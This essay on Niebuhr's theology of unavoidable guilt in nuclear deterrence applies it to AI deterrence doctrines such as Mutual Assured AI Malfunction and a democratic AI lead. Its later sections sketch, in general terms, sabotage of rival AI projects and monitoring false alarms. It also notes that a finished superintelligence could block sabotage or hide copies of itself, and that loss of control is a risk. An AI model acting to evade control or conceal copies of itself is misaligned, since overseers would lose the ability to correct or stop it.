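A critic in *Partisan Review* (1956) noticed how often Niebuhr called things inevitable, and thought this exposed him to the arguments in Isaiah Berlin's *Historical Inevitability*. Berlin had argued that we cannot sensibly blame people for what they could not help. By that reasoning "unavoidable guilt" is a contradiction, and a leader who hears that his guilt was unavoidable may conclude that he has none. Niebuhr's answer, in his theological works, was that people sin inevitably but not necessarily. Someone who drives for forty years will almost certainly break the speed limit, but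 he doesn't have to on any given trip. The distinction works better for a lifetime of small choices than for a single decision such as whether to keep the bomb.

John Howard Yoder, a Mennonite theologian and pacifist, objected on religious grounds. In "Reinhold Niebuhr and Christian Pacifism" (1955), he argued that Niebuhr took his idea of responsibility from the needs of the existing social order and then let it override Christian love. Yoder also thought Niebuhr had left out the church and the New Testament's promise that people can change. Without that promise, it is easy to go from observing that people keep sinning to making plans that assume they will.

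Stanley Hauerwas, whom Yoder strongly influenced, and Michael Broadway turned Niebuhr's idea of irony against him in "The Irony of Reinhold Niebuhr". They argued that Christian realism, though very good at exposing other people's ideologies, had itself become an ideology serving American liberal democracy. Niebuhr's use of "we" gives their argument some support. In chapter 1 of *Irony*, he writes, "We take, and must continue to take, morally hazardous actions to preserve our civilization," and by "we" he means the United States, not the church.

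Niebuhr's reputation suggests that many readers accepted his permission to use force but ignored his call for contrition. In *A revealing look at an American theological icon*, Grimsrud recalls that people in his graduate program in the 1980s used "Niebuhrian" to mean someone who was pessimistic about ideals, ready to use violence when necessary, and close to the political elite. Contrition doesn't seem to have been part of the meaning, though Grimsrud is a pacifist and may be remembering the least flattering use of the word.

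### Avoidable guilt

Niebuhr anticipated some of this. Just after the remark about morally hazardous actions, he warns Americans not to become "complacent about particular degrees of interest and passion" that corrupt their justice. He calls communism an object lesson in where such complacency leads. The word "degrees" matters because if nations can be more or less guilty, the fact that they are all guilty doesn't excuse any of them.

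Niebuhr's distinction between avoidable and unavoidable guilt could restrain a government in the same way. A government that has to threaten nuclear retaliation to protect its allies can still choose whether to aim at cities or at missile bases, and whether to keep five thousand warheads or five hundred. If the smaller threat would protect the allies just as well, the guilt for anything beyond it is avoidable. But Niebuhr never works through a case like this, and he gives no method for deciding which guilt is unavoidable. In practice the government decides, and it will be tempted to count most of what it wants to do as unavoidable.

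Niebuhr knew how strong that temptation was. In chapter 2, he quotes John Adams's warning to Jefferson that power "always thinks it has a great soul" and believes it is serving God while breaking his laws. Adams thought that ambition and resentment could win over the conscience. If he was right, a guilty conscience is a weak safeguard. Niebuhr also learned early to distrust fine language. During the 1919 peace conference, he wrote in his diary that Woodrow Wilson "believes too much in words", and that the other leaders were letting Wilson label the settlement while they decided what was in it. A confession of guilt, likewise, restrains a nuclear power only if it changes what that power does.

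In a review for the London Review of Books, David Bromwich finds a more practical form of restraint in Niebuhr's work. He writes that any good a nation does by violence is uncertain, but "the evil is real and palpable". A leader who kept this in mind would demand better evidence before using force.

### Bacevich and the drones

Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired Army officer, has done more than anyone else recently to present Niebuhr as a critic of American power. He wrote the introduction to the 2008 edition of *Irony*, which he considers the most important book ever written on American foreign policy, and he used the book to argue against the Iraq war and the hope of remaking the Middle East by force. Chivvis also reads Niebuhr as arguing for restraint. But the political theorist Jean Bethke Elshtain drew on Niebuhr to defend the war on terror. Long before these disagreements, the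 philosopher Sidney Hook, an opponent of Niebuhr's, found it paradoxical that people "so far apart in their allegiances" all felt close to Niebuhr, as quoted in Commonweal.

In his 2014 exchange with Fredericks, Bacevich conceded that *Irony* is "all but devoid of value" as a policy handbook. He compared Niebuhr's advice to a flashing yellow traffic light, which tells a driver to go carefully but not when, how fast or in which direction.

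Fredericks thought Niebuhr would probably have supported President Obama's drone strikes, even though they killed innocent people. His main reason was that Obama had weighed the alternatives and done "the dreadful moral calculus". This is close to what Chomsky described, because the president's awareness of guilt becomes a reason to approve of his actions. Fredericks added that Niebuhr would have warned against the remoteness of such weapons. In the 2013 speech that Fredericks admired, Obama also announced a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. Outsiders can ask whether his officers called off strikes because of this rule, even though they cannot measure how seriously a president takes his decisions.

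Korb (2005), in *Reading Niebuhr Instead*, says Niebuhr loved that Americans "really worried about the bomb" and used their power "never without guilt". Minto would presumably answer that Americans can worry without giving anything up. Researchers have since tried to measure whether Americans worry enough to refuse a nuclear strike.

### Would Americans approve another Hiroshima?

In 1945, 85% of Americans told Gallup they approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. By 2015, only 56% told the Pew Research Center it had been justified. Growing moral awareness could explain the drop, but so could Japan becoming an ally and the anger of the war fading. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino therefore asked Americans about an imaginary war in the present.

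Their respondents read a mock news article, described in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. In the story, the United States imposes severe sanctions on Iran for violating an agreement, Iran attacks an American warship, and an American invasion stalls. The president can push on to Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. The researchers randomly varied the story between groups.

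| What the group read | Share preferring the strike |
|---|---|
| Nuclear strike kills 100,000 civilians | about 56% |
| Nuclear strike kills 2 million civilians | about 48% |
| Conventional bombing kills 100,000 civilians | about 67% |
| Nuclear strike kills 100,000; the alternative is a compromise peace | about 40% |

About six in ten respondents said they would approve of the nuclear strike if the president ordered it, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million. The share who preferred the strike fell by only eight points when the toll rose from five civilians for each soldier saved to a hundred. Respondents were somewhat more reluctant to use a nuclear weapon than to kill the same number of people with ordinary bombs. Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes Sagan and Valentino's conclusion that "public opinion is unlikely to be a serious constraint on any president".

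In the experiment, most of those who favored the strike said the Iranian people were partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government. Their view is much closer to innocence than to tragedy in Niebuhr's sense, because it shifts some of the guilt to the victims. But the experiment does not show what admitting guilt would do, since someone could favor the strike and still feel terrible about it.

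Later studies complicate the result. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the conventional-bombing version in "The Stopping Power of Norms" (2020) and found that support fell when respondents had first considered the law and ethics of attacking civilians. This is the most direct evidence that moral awareness can restrain people, though restraint on a questionnaire may not carry over to a real decision. Sagan and Valentino, working with Janina Dill, also found considerable support for nuclear strikes in Britain, France and Israel, so the willingness is not unique to a nation that believes itself innocent.

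All these surveys leave out much of what a president would face, including the possibility that the strike would fail or that another nuclear power would respond. They are better evidence about whether voters would stop a president from ordering a strike than about whether he would decide against it.

### The taboo among leaders

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald examined American leaders' decisions about nuclear weapons in the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. None of the enemies in these wars had its own nuclear weapons, so she thought fear of retaliation could not fully explain why the United States stopped using the bomb after 1945. She argued that officials gradually came to see nuclear weapons as something civilized countries do not use.

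Some of her best evidence comes from leaders who resented this. In March 1953 Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that "somehow or other the tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. They would hardly have complained about it if it hadn't restrained them. But Dulles conceded that world opinion held them back, and neither man sounds guilty.

Other explanations rely less on morality. North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful backers, and American planners often doubted that nuclear weapons would achieve much against dispersed troops. T. V. Paul, another political scientist, prefers to call non-use a "tradition", which leaders kept up partly because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and set a dangerous precedent. Moral and practical motives are hard to separate, since a leader who thinks nuclear weapons are wrong will usually also have practical reasons not to use them.

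Even if Tannenwald is right, her case supports Niebuhr less than it might seem to. A taboo is strongest when nobody seriously considers breaking it, but Niebuhr's responsible leader keeps the option open and expects to be guilty if he takes it. The taboo is closer to Anscombe's flat prohibition on killing the innocent. Talk of unavoidable guilt might even weaken the taboo by teaching leaders that a decent person can break it as long as he regrets it.

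### Did guilt ever change the plans?

One way to tell restraint from excuse is to look at what happened after a leader admitted guilt, or at least expressed horror. If the admission restrained the government, it should have changed the targets, the number of weapons or the policy on first use, and the government should have given up something it wanted. If the policy would have been the same without it, the admission may have served as an excuse.

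Truman is a partial example of guilt restraining a nuclear power. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan had offered to surrender that day, and the next bomb was not ready, so he gave up little by stopping. But he also insisted that only the president could decide to use atomic weapons, against the wishes of officers who wanted custody of them, and said in 1948 that the bomb was not a military weapon because it killed women and children. His horror seems to have affected who could order an attack, but it did not limit the number of bombs, which had grown to about 800 by the end of 1952.

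General Lee Butler, who commanded American strategic nuclear forces in the early 1990s, went much further in words. Chomsky's *Why National Security Has Nothing to Do with Security* quotes him as saying that he had been among the "most avid" believers in nuclear weapons and that they had "served us extremely ill". Butler had cut the target list heavily while in command, but the Soviet Union was collapsing then, which made many of the targets pointless, and he confessed publicly only after he retired.

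Obama comes closest to a direct test, because he called Niebuhr one of his favorite philosophers and said in Prague in 2009 that the United States had "a moral responsibility to act" as the only country to have used a nuclear weapon. In 2013 his government told planners not to target civilian populations intentionally, though officials had been saying something similar for decades. In 2016 he considered promising that the United States would not use nuclear weapons first, but he dropped the idea when advisers and allies objected. The American stockpile fell from about 5,100 warheads in 2009 to about 4,000 in 2016. Obama's sense of responsibility may have contributed to that reduction, but the stockpile had fallen faster under George W. Bush, from about 10,500 to about 5,100, without any comparable talk of moral responsibility.

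Niebuhr's own advice sometimes connected guilt with restraint. In a 1946 editorial he defended repentance over Hiroshima and proposed no first use of nuclear weapons, and in 1958 his horror at tactical weapons ended his interest in limited nuclear war. But in *Irony* he wrote of prospective guilt without asking the government to change anything about its weapons.

The clearest evidence that admitting guilt restrains a nuclear power would be a country that gave up first use because its leaders thought it wrong, against the advice of their own military. China has promised since its first test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. But it first made that promise without admitting guilt, in a statement that presented China as a peaceful country arming itself against American nuclear blackmail.

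## How would deterrence between AI powers work?

Governments have relied on nuclear deterrence for more than seventy years, and some writers now propose two very different ways to apply the idea to artificial intelligence. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, so every power's projects would have to stay vulnerable. Under the other approach, the United States and its allies would build such a strong lead in AI that no rival would dare to challenge them. Doing both would be hard, because MAIM's supporters expect China to sabotage a decisive American lead.

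The argument for MAIM is mainly about superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Other writers discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match humans at a wide variety of tasks. According to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the race between the leading AI powers, particularly the United States and China, is likely to intensify as AGI gets closer.

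### The argument for MAIM

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A state that controlled the first superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state.
2. A state that built one and lost control of it might endanger every other state too.
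3. Rival governments would therefore see the project as a threat to their survival, whether or not it went as planned.
4. They could sabotage it fairly easily, and would rather do so than wait.
5. A government that expected sabotage would have little reason to make the attempt.

The danger might appear quickly, because AI can help build better AI. Once AI systems could do all of an AI researcher's work, a company could run thousands of copies day and night, and each improvement would speed up the next. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this an intelligence recursion. A lead of a few months could then become impossible to close, so rivals would want to act early.

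TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents the argument to general readers from several countries' points of view. If China came close to superintelligence, the United States might threaten cyberattacks on its data centers, and Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might do the same to the United States. Russia has little chance of winning the race, but it could still stop someone else from winning.

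A government that wanted to stop a rival's AI project would have several options short of war. It could begin with espionage, to learn what the rival was building and where. Next it could bribe or blackmail employees to tamper with the system, or have hackers secretly spoil its training. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, is a precedent, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. If hidden sabotage failed, the government could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling systems or power supply. Missile strikes on data centers would be a further step, and threats against targets unrelated to AI would be the last. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that anyone would need to use missiles.

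They also propose ways to make the threat less dangerous. Governments should explain this ladder of responses to one another, so nobody mistakes an attack on an AI project for the start of a general war. They should build large data centers far from cities, so even a missile strike would kill few people. A government with better cyberweapons would also need missiles less. Rivals should be able to inspect each other's projects, perhaps with AI tools that check what a data center is doing without revealing trade secrets. Companies could then keep selling ordinary AI services without interference.

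### Vulnerable projects and secure weapons

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), a condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first. But Jason Ross Arnold points out in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that retaliation is not MAIM's core mechanism. Under MAIM, a government attacks first to stop something that hasn't happened yet, whereas a nuclear power retaliates after it is attacked.

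This makes the threat closer to preventive war than to nuclear retaliation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM probably the most widely discussed answer to the dangers of the race. It notes that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes "lashed out in preventive wars".

The difference affects how long a government can safely wait. A country with missile submarines can take time to check an alarming radar signal, but one that suspects a rival's AI project may not get another chance to stop it after waiting. This is because a finished superintelligence could help its owner block sabotage or hide copies of itself.

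MAIM also reverses the advice of strategists like Ellsberg, who wanted weapons that were hard to destroy, because it works only if data centers are easy to disable. If a government starts moving its data centers under a mountain, its rivals have a reason to attack before it finishes, even if it only wants to protect them. This is the commitment problem again, because nobody can be sure what the government will do once its projects are safe.

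On the other hand, MAIM puts far fewer lives at risk than nuclear deterrence does. If the threat fails to deter and nobody escalates, the sabotage ruins a data center rather than a country. For the same reason, a threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war on behalf of an ally.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", because sabotage is relatively easy. Data centers are certainly vulnerable. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though as part of its war with the United States and apparently not to stop an AI project.

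But deterrence requires more than the ability to attack. The rival also has to know what would provoke an attack and believe that it would come. No government has publicly threatened to sabotage a foreign project for getting too close to superintelligence, and several American companies say openly that they are trying to build it. Governments may be making such threats in secret, but on the public evidence, sabotage is possible and fear of it isn't deterring anyone.

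### Most alarms could be false

Arnold finds MAIM compelling, but he argues that it depends on governments observing one another's progress, which is hard. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but a photograph of a data center shows its size, not whether its computers are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a system to do AI research. Progress can also come from better methods instead of more computers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with a model that rivaled more expensive ones from the United States.

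MAIM's defenders can reply that governments need not rely on satellites. A leading AI project employs hundreds or thousands of people, buys its chips from a few suppliers and uses a lot of electricity, so spies have many ways to learn about it. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a government would miss a bid for dominance, but it does less to address the fear that a government would see a bid where there is none.

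Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of large AI projects are bids for dominance. Monitoring catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the other projects. In 1,000 assessments, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids for dominance | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other projects | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 alarms, 95 are false, or about two in three. Harmless projects outnumber the real bids by nineteen to one, so even monitoring that sounds accurate produces mostly false alarms if it wrongly flags a small share of them. For half the alarms to be right, the monitoring could flag no more than 4.7% of the harmless projects, and for nine in ten to be right, only about 0.5%.

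A second check would help a great deal if it made different mistakes. If analysts checked each alarm against an equally good but independent source, about 50 alarms would remain, and only about one in five would be false. They would also miss more of the real bids, catching 81% instead of 90%. Two sources that relied on the same photographs or informant would tend to make the same mistakes.

If an alarm has a 32% chance of being right, a government's best response depends on how much harm each option would cause. Suppose a rival's dominance would mean a loss of 100. A cyberattack would stop a real bid for dominance half the time and cause a loss of 5 through retaliation and damaged relations, so it is worthwhile if the alarm is more than 10% likely to be right. A missile strike would stop a real bid 90% of the time but cause a loss of 60, because it might start a war, so it is worthwhile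 only if the alarm is more than 67% likely to be right.

On these figures, the government should launch the cyberattack but not the missiles, which supports MAIM's preference for milder sabotage. But a government that followed this rule would attack about two harmless projects for every real bid. The owners of the harmless projects would know they had not provoked an attack, and might reasonably conclude that the attacker was making a bid of its own.

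### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military came close to acting on a false alarm that began with an AI system (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 18 September 2026). An intelligence report circulated across the military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

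According to the CNN account quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed troops were preparing to board the ship and military planes were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They called off the operation after finding that an analyst at a special operations command had produced the report with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the ship's cargo. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

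The story rests on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying or where it was going, and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Boarding the ship might not have led to fighting.

The ship had nothing to do with superintelligence, and people caught the mistake in time, as they did in the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983. But the officers who handled those alarms knew their information came from a warning system that could malfunction. In 2026 the chatbot's error reached commanders as part of an ordinary intelligence report, and officials apparently did not learn how the analyst had identified the cargo until the operation was about to begin. Governments that monitor foreign AI projects will have to sort through large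 amounts of ambiguous information, probably with AI, and they could make the same mistake about a data center.

### Unclear red lines

Even with perfect information, governments might disagree about what counts as a bid for dominance. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI might be "neither discrete nor observable". Companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, and they may hand over the rest of their research gradually, in which case there will be no single day on which a project becomes dangerous.

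A government could draw its red line in several places, each with its own problem. A limit on how much AI research AI systems may do would address the fear of an intelligence recursion, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether a rival was obeying it. They could check a limit on computing power more easily, but it would go out of date as methods improved. A ban on particular military uses might be the clearest, but by the time a rival broke it, sabotage could be too late.

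Nuclear powers have lived with unclear red lines too. The United States never told the Soviet Union exactly which moves in Europe would lead to nuclear war, and Schelling thought that some uncertainty made threats more effective. But Soviet leaders would have known if they had invaded West Germany, whereas a government might cross a line in AI research without realizing it, especially if a private company was doing the research.

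Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered several of MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into a permanent advantage, and that capable states would probably threaten sabotage even without a written doctrine. They think stabilizing measures could turn that impulse into a system of deterrence, and they see the lack of clear red lines as a reason to start discussing them.

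This is a good reply if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about what states would do, because the alternative to a well-managed threat would then be a badly managed one. But if governments would otherwise tolerate a rival's lead, as the United States tolerated the growing Soviet arsenal in the 1950s, then preparing to sabotage each other could create a new danger.

### Would sabotage stop anyone?

MAIM works only if several conditions hold. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney restates the argument as three claims leading to two conclusions and weighs each claim separately. This is useful because every step can be likely while the whole sequence is unlikely. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a government would see a rival's project as a threat to its survival, a 70% chance that it would then attack, and a 70% chance that the attack would work. The chance of all three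 is about 34%.

The last of these steps has drawn particular doubt. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), assesses how far the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. One problem is that sabotage may only delay a project. Its owner can rebuild a data center, the researchers keep their knowledge, and copies of the AI system may survive elsewhere. The repeated attacks on Iran's nuclear program give little reason to expect that sabotage would have a lasting effect.

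MAIM's supporters can answer that even a year's delay might give governments time to negotiate. A large data center takes much longer to build than to disable, and an attacker can strike more than once. But repeated attacks amount to a long campaign, and the rival will learn from each one, spread its computers over more sites and perhaps strike back.

Deterrence under MAIM is also difficult because the potential gain is so large. A nuclear attacker risks losing far more than it could gain. A state whose AI project fails may lose only the project, but success could give it power over everyone else. The threat of sabotage therefore has to work mostly by making success unlikely, which strategists call deterrence by denial.

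The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a race in which everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. A state that holds back while its rival races still runs that risk, and it also loses its sovereignty if the rival succeeds. On this account, states will treat mutual destruction as a "cost of doing business" and race even when a catastrophe is likely.

Another invented example shows when this is true. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to each of two countries, the present situation 50, losing 0 and a catastrophe −100. If either country races, there is a 30% chance of catastrophe. If both race and there is no catastrophe, they are equally likely to win. The table gives the average result for country A.

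| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50 | −30 |
| A races | 40 | 5 |

A does better by racing if B races, as the Lowy Institute's argument predicts, but by holding back if B holds back. At this level of risk, neither country has reason to race unless it expects the other to. If the risk of catastrophe falls below 25%, racing becomes the better choice whatever the other country does, so a race may be harder to prevent when people think the technology is fairly safe.

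The ability to sabotage a rival could make it safer to hold back and so calm the race, but only if the sabotage is quite reliable. Suppose A can stop B's project 80% of the time, and that doing so restores the present situation. Holding back while B races is then worth 34 to A instead of −30, and racing while also sabotaging B is worth 33. These figures leave out the downsides of sabotage for A, which are the same in both cases. A just barely prefers to hold back, and it would prefer to race if its sabotage worked less than about 78% of the time. A worried government whose sabotage is unreliable therefore has good reason to race and sabotage at the same time.

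### Deterrence through a lead

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed instead that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only for a time. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it.

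Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. He hoped countries would keep joining until even the coalition's worst adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing with a stronger opponent. The best result would be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant, as they seemed to be when the Soviet Union broke up.

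In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that he was not sure nuclear weapons would protect a country from a rival with much better AI. Powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. He thought democracies needed AI to defend themselves against autocracies, but should not use it for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens.

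If Amodei is right about submarines, a large AI lead could bring back the fear of surprise attack that secure retaliation had reduced. A country that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have a reason to use its weapons, or at least threaten to, while they still worked. Even if the leading country did not intend to attack, its rival would have to trust its word. The danger would be greatest while the leader was still building its lead, because the rival would then have the most to lose by waiting.

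Palantir, an American company that sells data and AI software to armed forces, has made a blunter case. In 2026 it published a summary of *The Technological Republic* (2025), a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and Nicholas Zamiska. In the summary, Palantir announced that the atomic age of deterrence was ending and a new one built on AI was about to begin. Karp and Zamiska argue that adversaries will build AI weapons whatever Americans decide, so the United States should build them first. Palantir would profit if governments agreed. The book's argument is a reason not to fall behind, but it doesn't show what threat AI would pose to an enemy, or why the enemy would fear it more than a nuclear threat.

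In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a more detailed Pentagon strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force. He said in a speech quoted by Slashdot that he wanted to "ensure we lead in military AI". The strategy called for giving the armed forces the newest commercial models within thirty days of their public release. According to the strategy, moving too slowly would be riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that may not do quite what its users intend. One of its projects, Project Grant, is meant to replace fixed deterrent postures with pressure that commanders can adjust and measure.

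The analyst misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo only months later, while working for this military. CNN's story does not show that the strategy led the analyst to use a chatbot, but the incident is a reminder that faster adoption can make a military less reliable as well as more powerful.

The American nuclear monopoly is a rough historical test of deterrence through a lead. It did not prevent the Berlin blockade or stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. Supporters of this approach could fairly say that the Soviet Union also didn't attack Western Europe, and that an AI lead might grow with time, whereas the nuclear monopoly was bound to end. An AI lead could plausibly grow if AI can speed up its own development. But that prospect would also frighten China most, and MAIM is based on that fear.

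A government that believes it is losing a race may also be wrong about where its rival stands. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, compares this mistake to the argument that China will win the AI race if the United States slows down. Vagle thinks people who make this argument misjudge China's capabilities. If Vagle is right, the United States could develop AI more cautiously without losing its lead.

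### What *Superpowers and AGI* recommends

In the CNAS study, Stokes questions an assumption behind both approaches, that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will dominate. He supposes for the sake of argument that AGI exists or soon will, and asks how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. He argues that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence. To do so, it would need AGI to do particular valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes not work.

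Stokes describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power:

- faster economic growth
- more influence over the information people see around the world
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the rest

A country could lose power by building AGI if it lost control of the system or if the disruption weakened its own society. The advantage of building AGI first is therefore smaller and less certain than under the winner-takes-all argument, which weakens the case both for racing and for sabotaging rivals.

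He also doubts that China is racing for AGI as single-mindedly as many Americans suppose. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. Under MAIM, an American government that treated every large Chinese project as a bid for dominance would have even more false alarms.

Press coverage of Stokes's work concentrated on military force, as in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). Stokes wants the government to consider whether it could use diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centers to stop China from reaching AGI first. He said at an online event that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. William Hartung, an arms analyst, replied that striking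 data centers over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

The executive summary of the CNAS study has a different balance. Of its nine recommendations, one is to run an exercise on whether, when and how to block a Chinese AGI project, and another is to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. The rest cover matters such as keeping American technology out of Chinese AI projects, helping society to adjust, and offering other countries AI compatible with democracy. The proposed exercise also bears on the claim that MAIM describes the present, because if Washington still needs to practice deciding when it would intervene, it probably isn't making a clear threat yet.

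Stokes also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI, such as computing power, and the abilities of the most advanced systems. He wants the United States to discuss AGI with its allies and China. Presidents Trump and Xi talked about AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. MAIM would also need such a channel, because governments have to explain their red lines before rivals can respect them.

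## What does Niebuhr's reading suggest about AI deterrence?

Niebuhr died in 1971 and wrote nothing about AI, so readers have to infer what he would have thought of MAIM, or of a decisive AI lead, from what he wrote about the bomb. Religious writers have recently addressed AI and war, but most don't discuss these two doctrines.

### Religious writers on AI and arms

One scholar of religion has argued that Niebuhr's Christian realism suits both nuclear weapons and AI, because Niebuhr took human selfishness seriously but still thought people were capable of justice. On this view, both dangers call for a balance of power backed by law and international institutions. This summarizes Niebuhr fairly, but it is compatible with almost any policy other than surrender or conquest.

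*Christian Realism and Black Boxes of AI-Enabled Warfare* (Phillips, 2026) compares AI to the Urim and Thummim, the oracles through which God spoke in Exodus. The article, written for Providence, a journal of Christianity and American foreign policy, warns that people may treat AI as a "black box" whose answers come from a source nobody can know. The officers who nearly boarded the Chinese ship had relied on such an answer without realizing it. A commander who stops checking a machine because it is usually right resembles Niebuhr's wise man, whose confidence in his wisdom keeps him ignorant.

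Pope Leo XIV has written about AI and arms at greater length in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of church teaching. *‘AI needs to be disarmed’* reports that he presented it on 25 May 2026 with the words "Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed". Charles Camosy, a Catholic moral theologian, explains in the Washington Examiner's *The AI arms race* (2026) that Leo wants AI not only removed from weapons but also "freed from the logic of armed competition" between companies as well as countries. Leo looks to treaties, shared control of data and mandatory human oversight to achieve this. Love (2026), in *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical*, emphasizes that he gives the task to citizens and the people who build AI as well as to governments.

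Leo also calls just war theory "outdated" and says dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness resolve conflicts more effectively. Niebuhr would probably have found this too hopeful, since he thought justice needed power as well as goodwill. But Leo admits that the United Nations is weak and that rivalry makes even modest agreements hard to reach. He also asks pardon for the Church's complicity in slavery, the kind of contrition Niebuhr wanted from nations.

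Camosy answers skeptics by pointing out that people once called the abolition of slavery, the Geneva Conventions and nuclear nonproliferation naive too. Nonproliferation is the closest precedent, but it supports him only in part. The nonproliferation treaty helped keep most countries from building the bomb, but it didn't disarm those that already had it. An AI treaty on that model might stop latecomers without ending the race between the United States and China.

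### Can one side be trusted with dominance?

People who want their side to lead in AI often speak as if its dominance needed no defense. According to Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to stop states from passing laws that would obstruct the "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". Two months later President Trump postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new AI models. "We're leading everybody," he said, and he did not want to get in the way of that. Dario Amodei is much more worried about the technology, but he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

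Amodei's sentence compares two dangers, and someone can think Chinese dominance would be worse without thinking American dominance would be safe. Niebuhr made a similar comparison between the United States and the Soviet Union. Amodei does not assume democracies are innocent, since he has also warned them against using AI to spy on their own citizens, a warning that Trump's remark does not include.

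Even the careful version conflicts with chapter 1 of *Irony*, where Niebuhr doubts that the winners of an atomic war, including his own country if it won, could rule the world justly. A lead that produced Amodei's "eternal 1991" would give democracies similar unchallenged power without a war, and foreigners would have to rely on the democracies' good intentions.

MAIM does not depend on innocence in this way, because it treats any state that controls a superintelligence as a danger to the others. This is close to John Cotton's advice about limiting power, which Niebuhr admired. In practice, however, an American government could still assume its own innocence by threatening to sabotage Chinese projects while calling any Chinese threat against American projects aggression. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) considers the national chauvinism that Niebuhr diagnosed in the 1950s "no less pervasive"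 among American foreign-policy officials and experts today, so this is a realistic worry.

### A smaller wrong, done sooner

Nuclear deterrence troubled Niebuhr because it required a readiness to kill enormous numbers of civilians. MAIM instead requires a readiness to ruin computers, and a cyberattack on the cooling system of a remote data center might kill nobody, in which case Anscombe's objection to killing the innocent would not apply. Even a missile strike at night could kill fewer people than an ordinary air raid. The threat is still somewhat wrong, since carrying it out would destroy other people's property and might interrupt services they depend on, but it is hard to call it tragic in the way that threatening to destroy cities is.

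Escalation could change that. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a missile strike on a data center has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 100 million people. The strike's expected toll is then a million deaths, even if the data center is empty. If a cyberattack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting the same war, its expected toll is 10,000 deaths.

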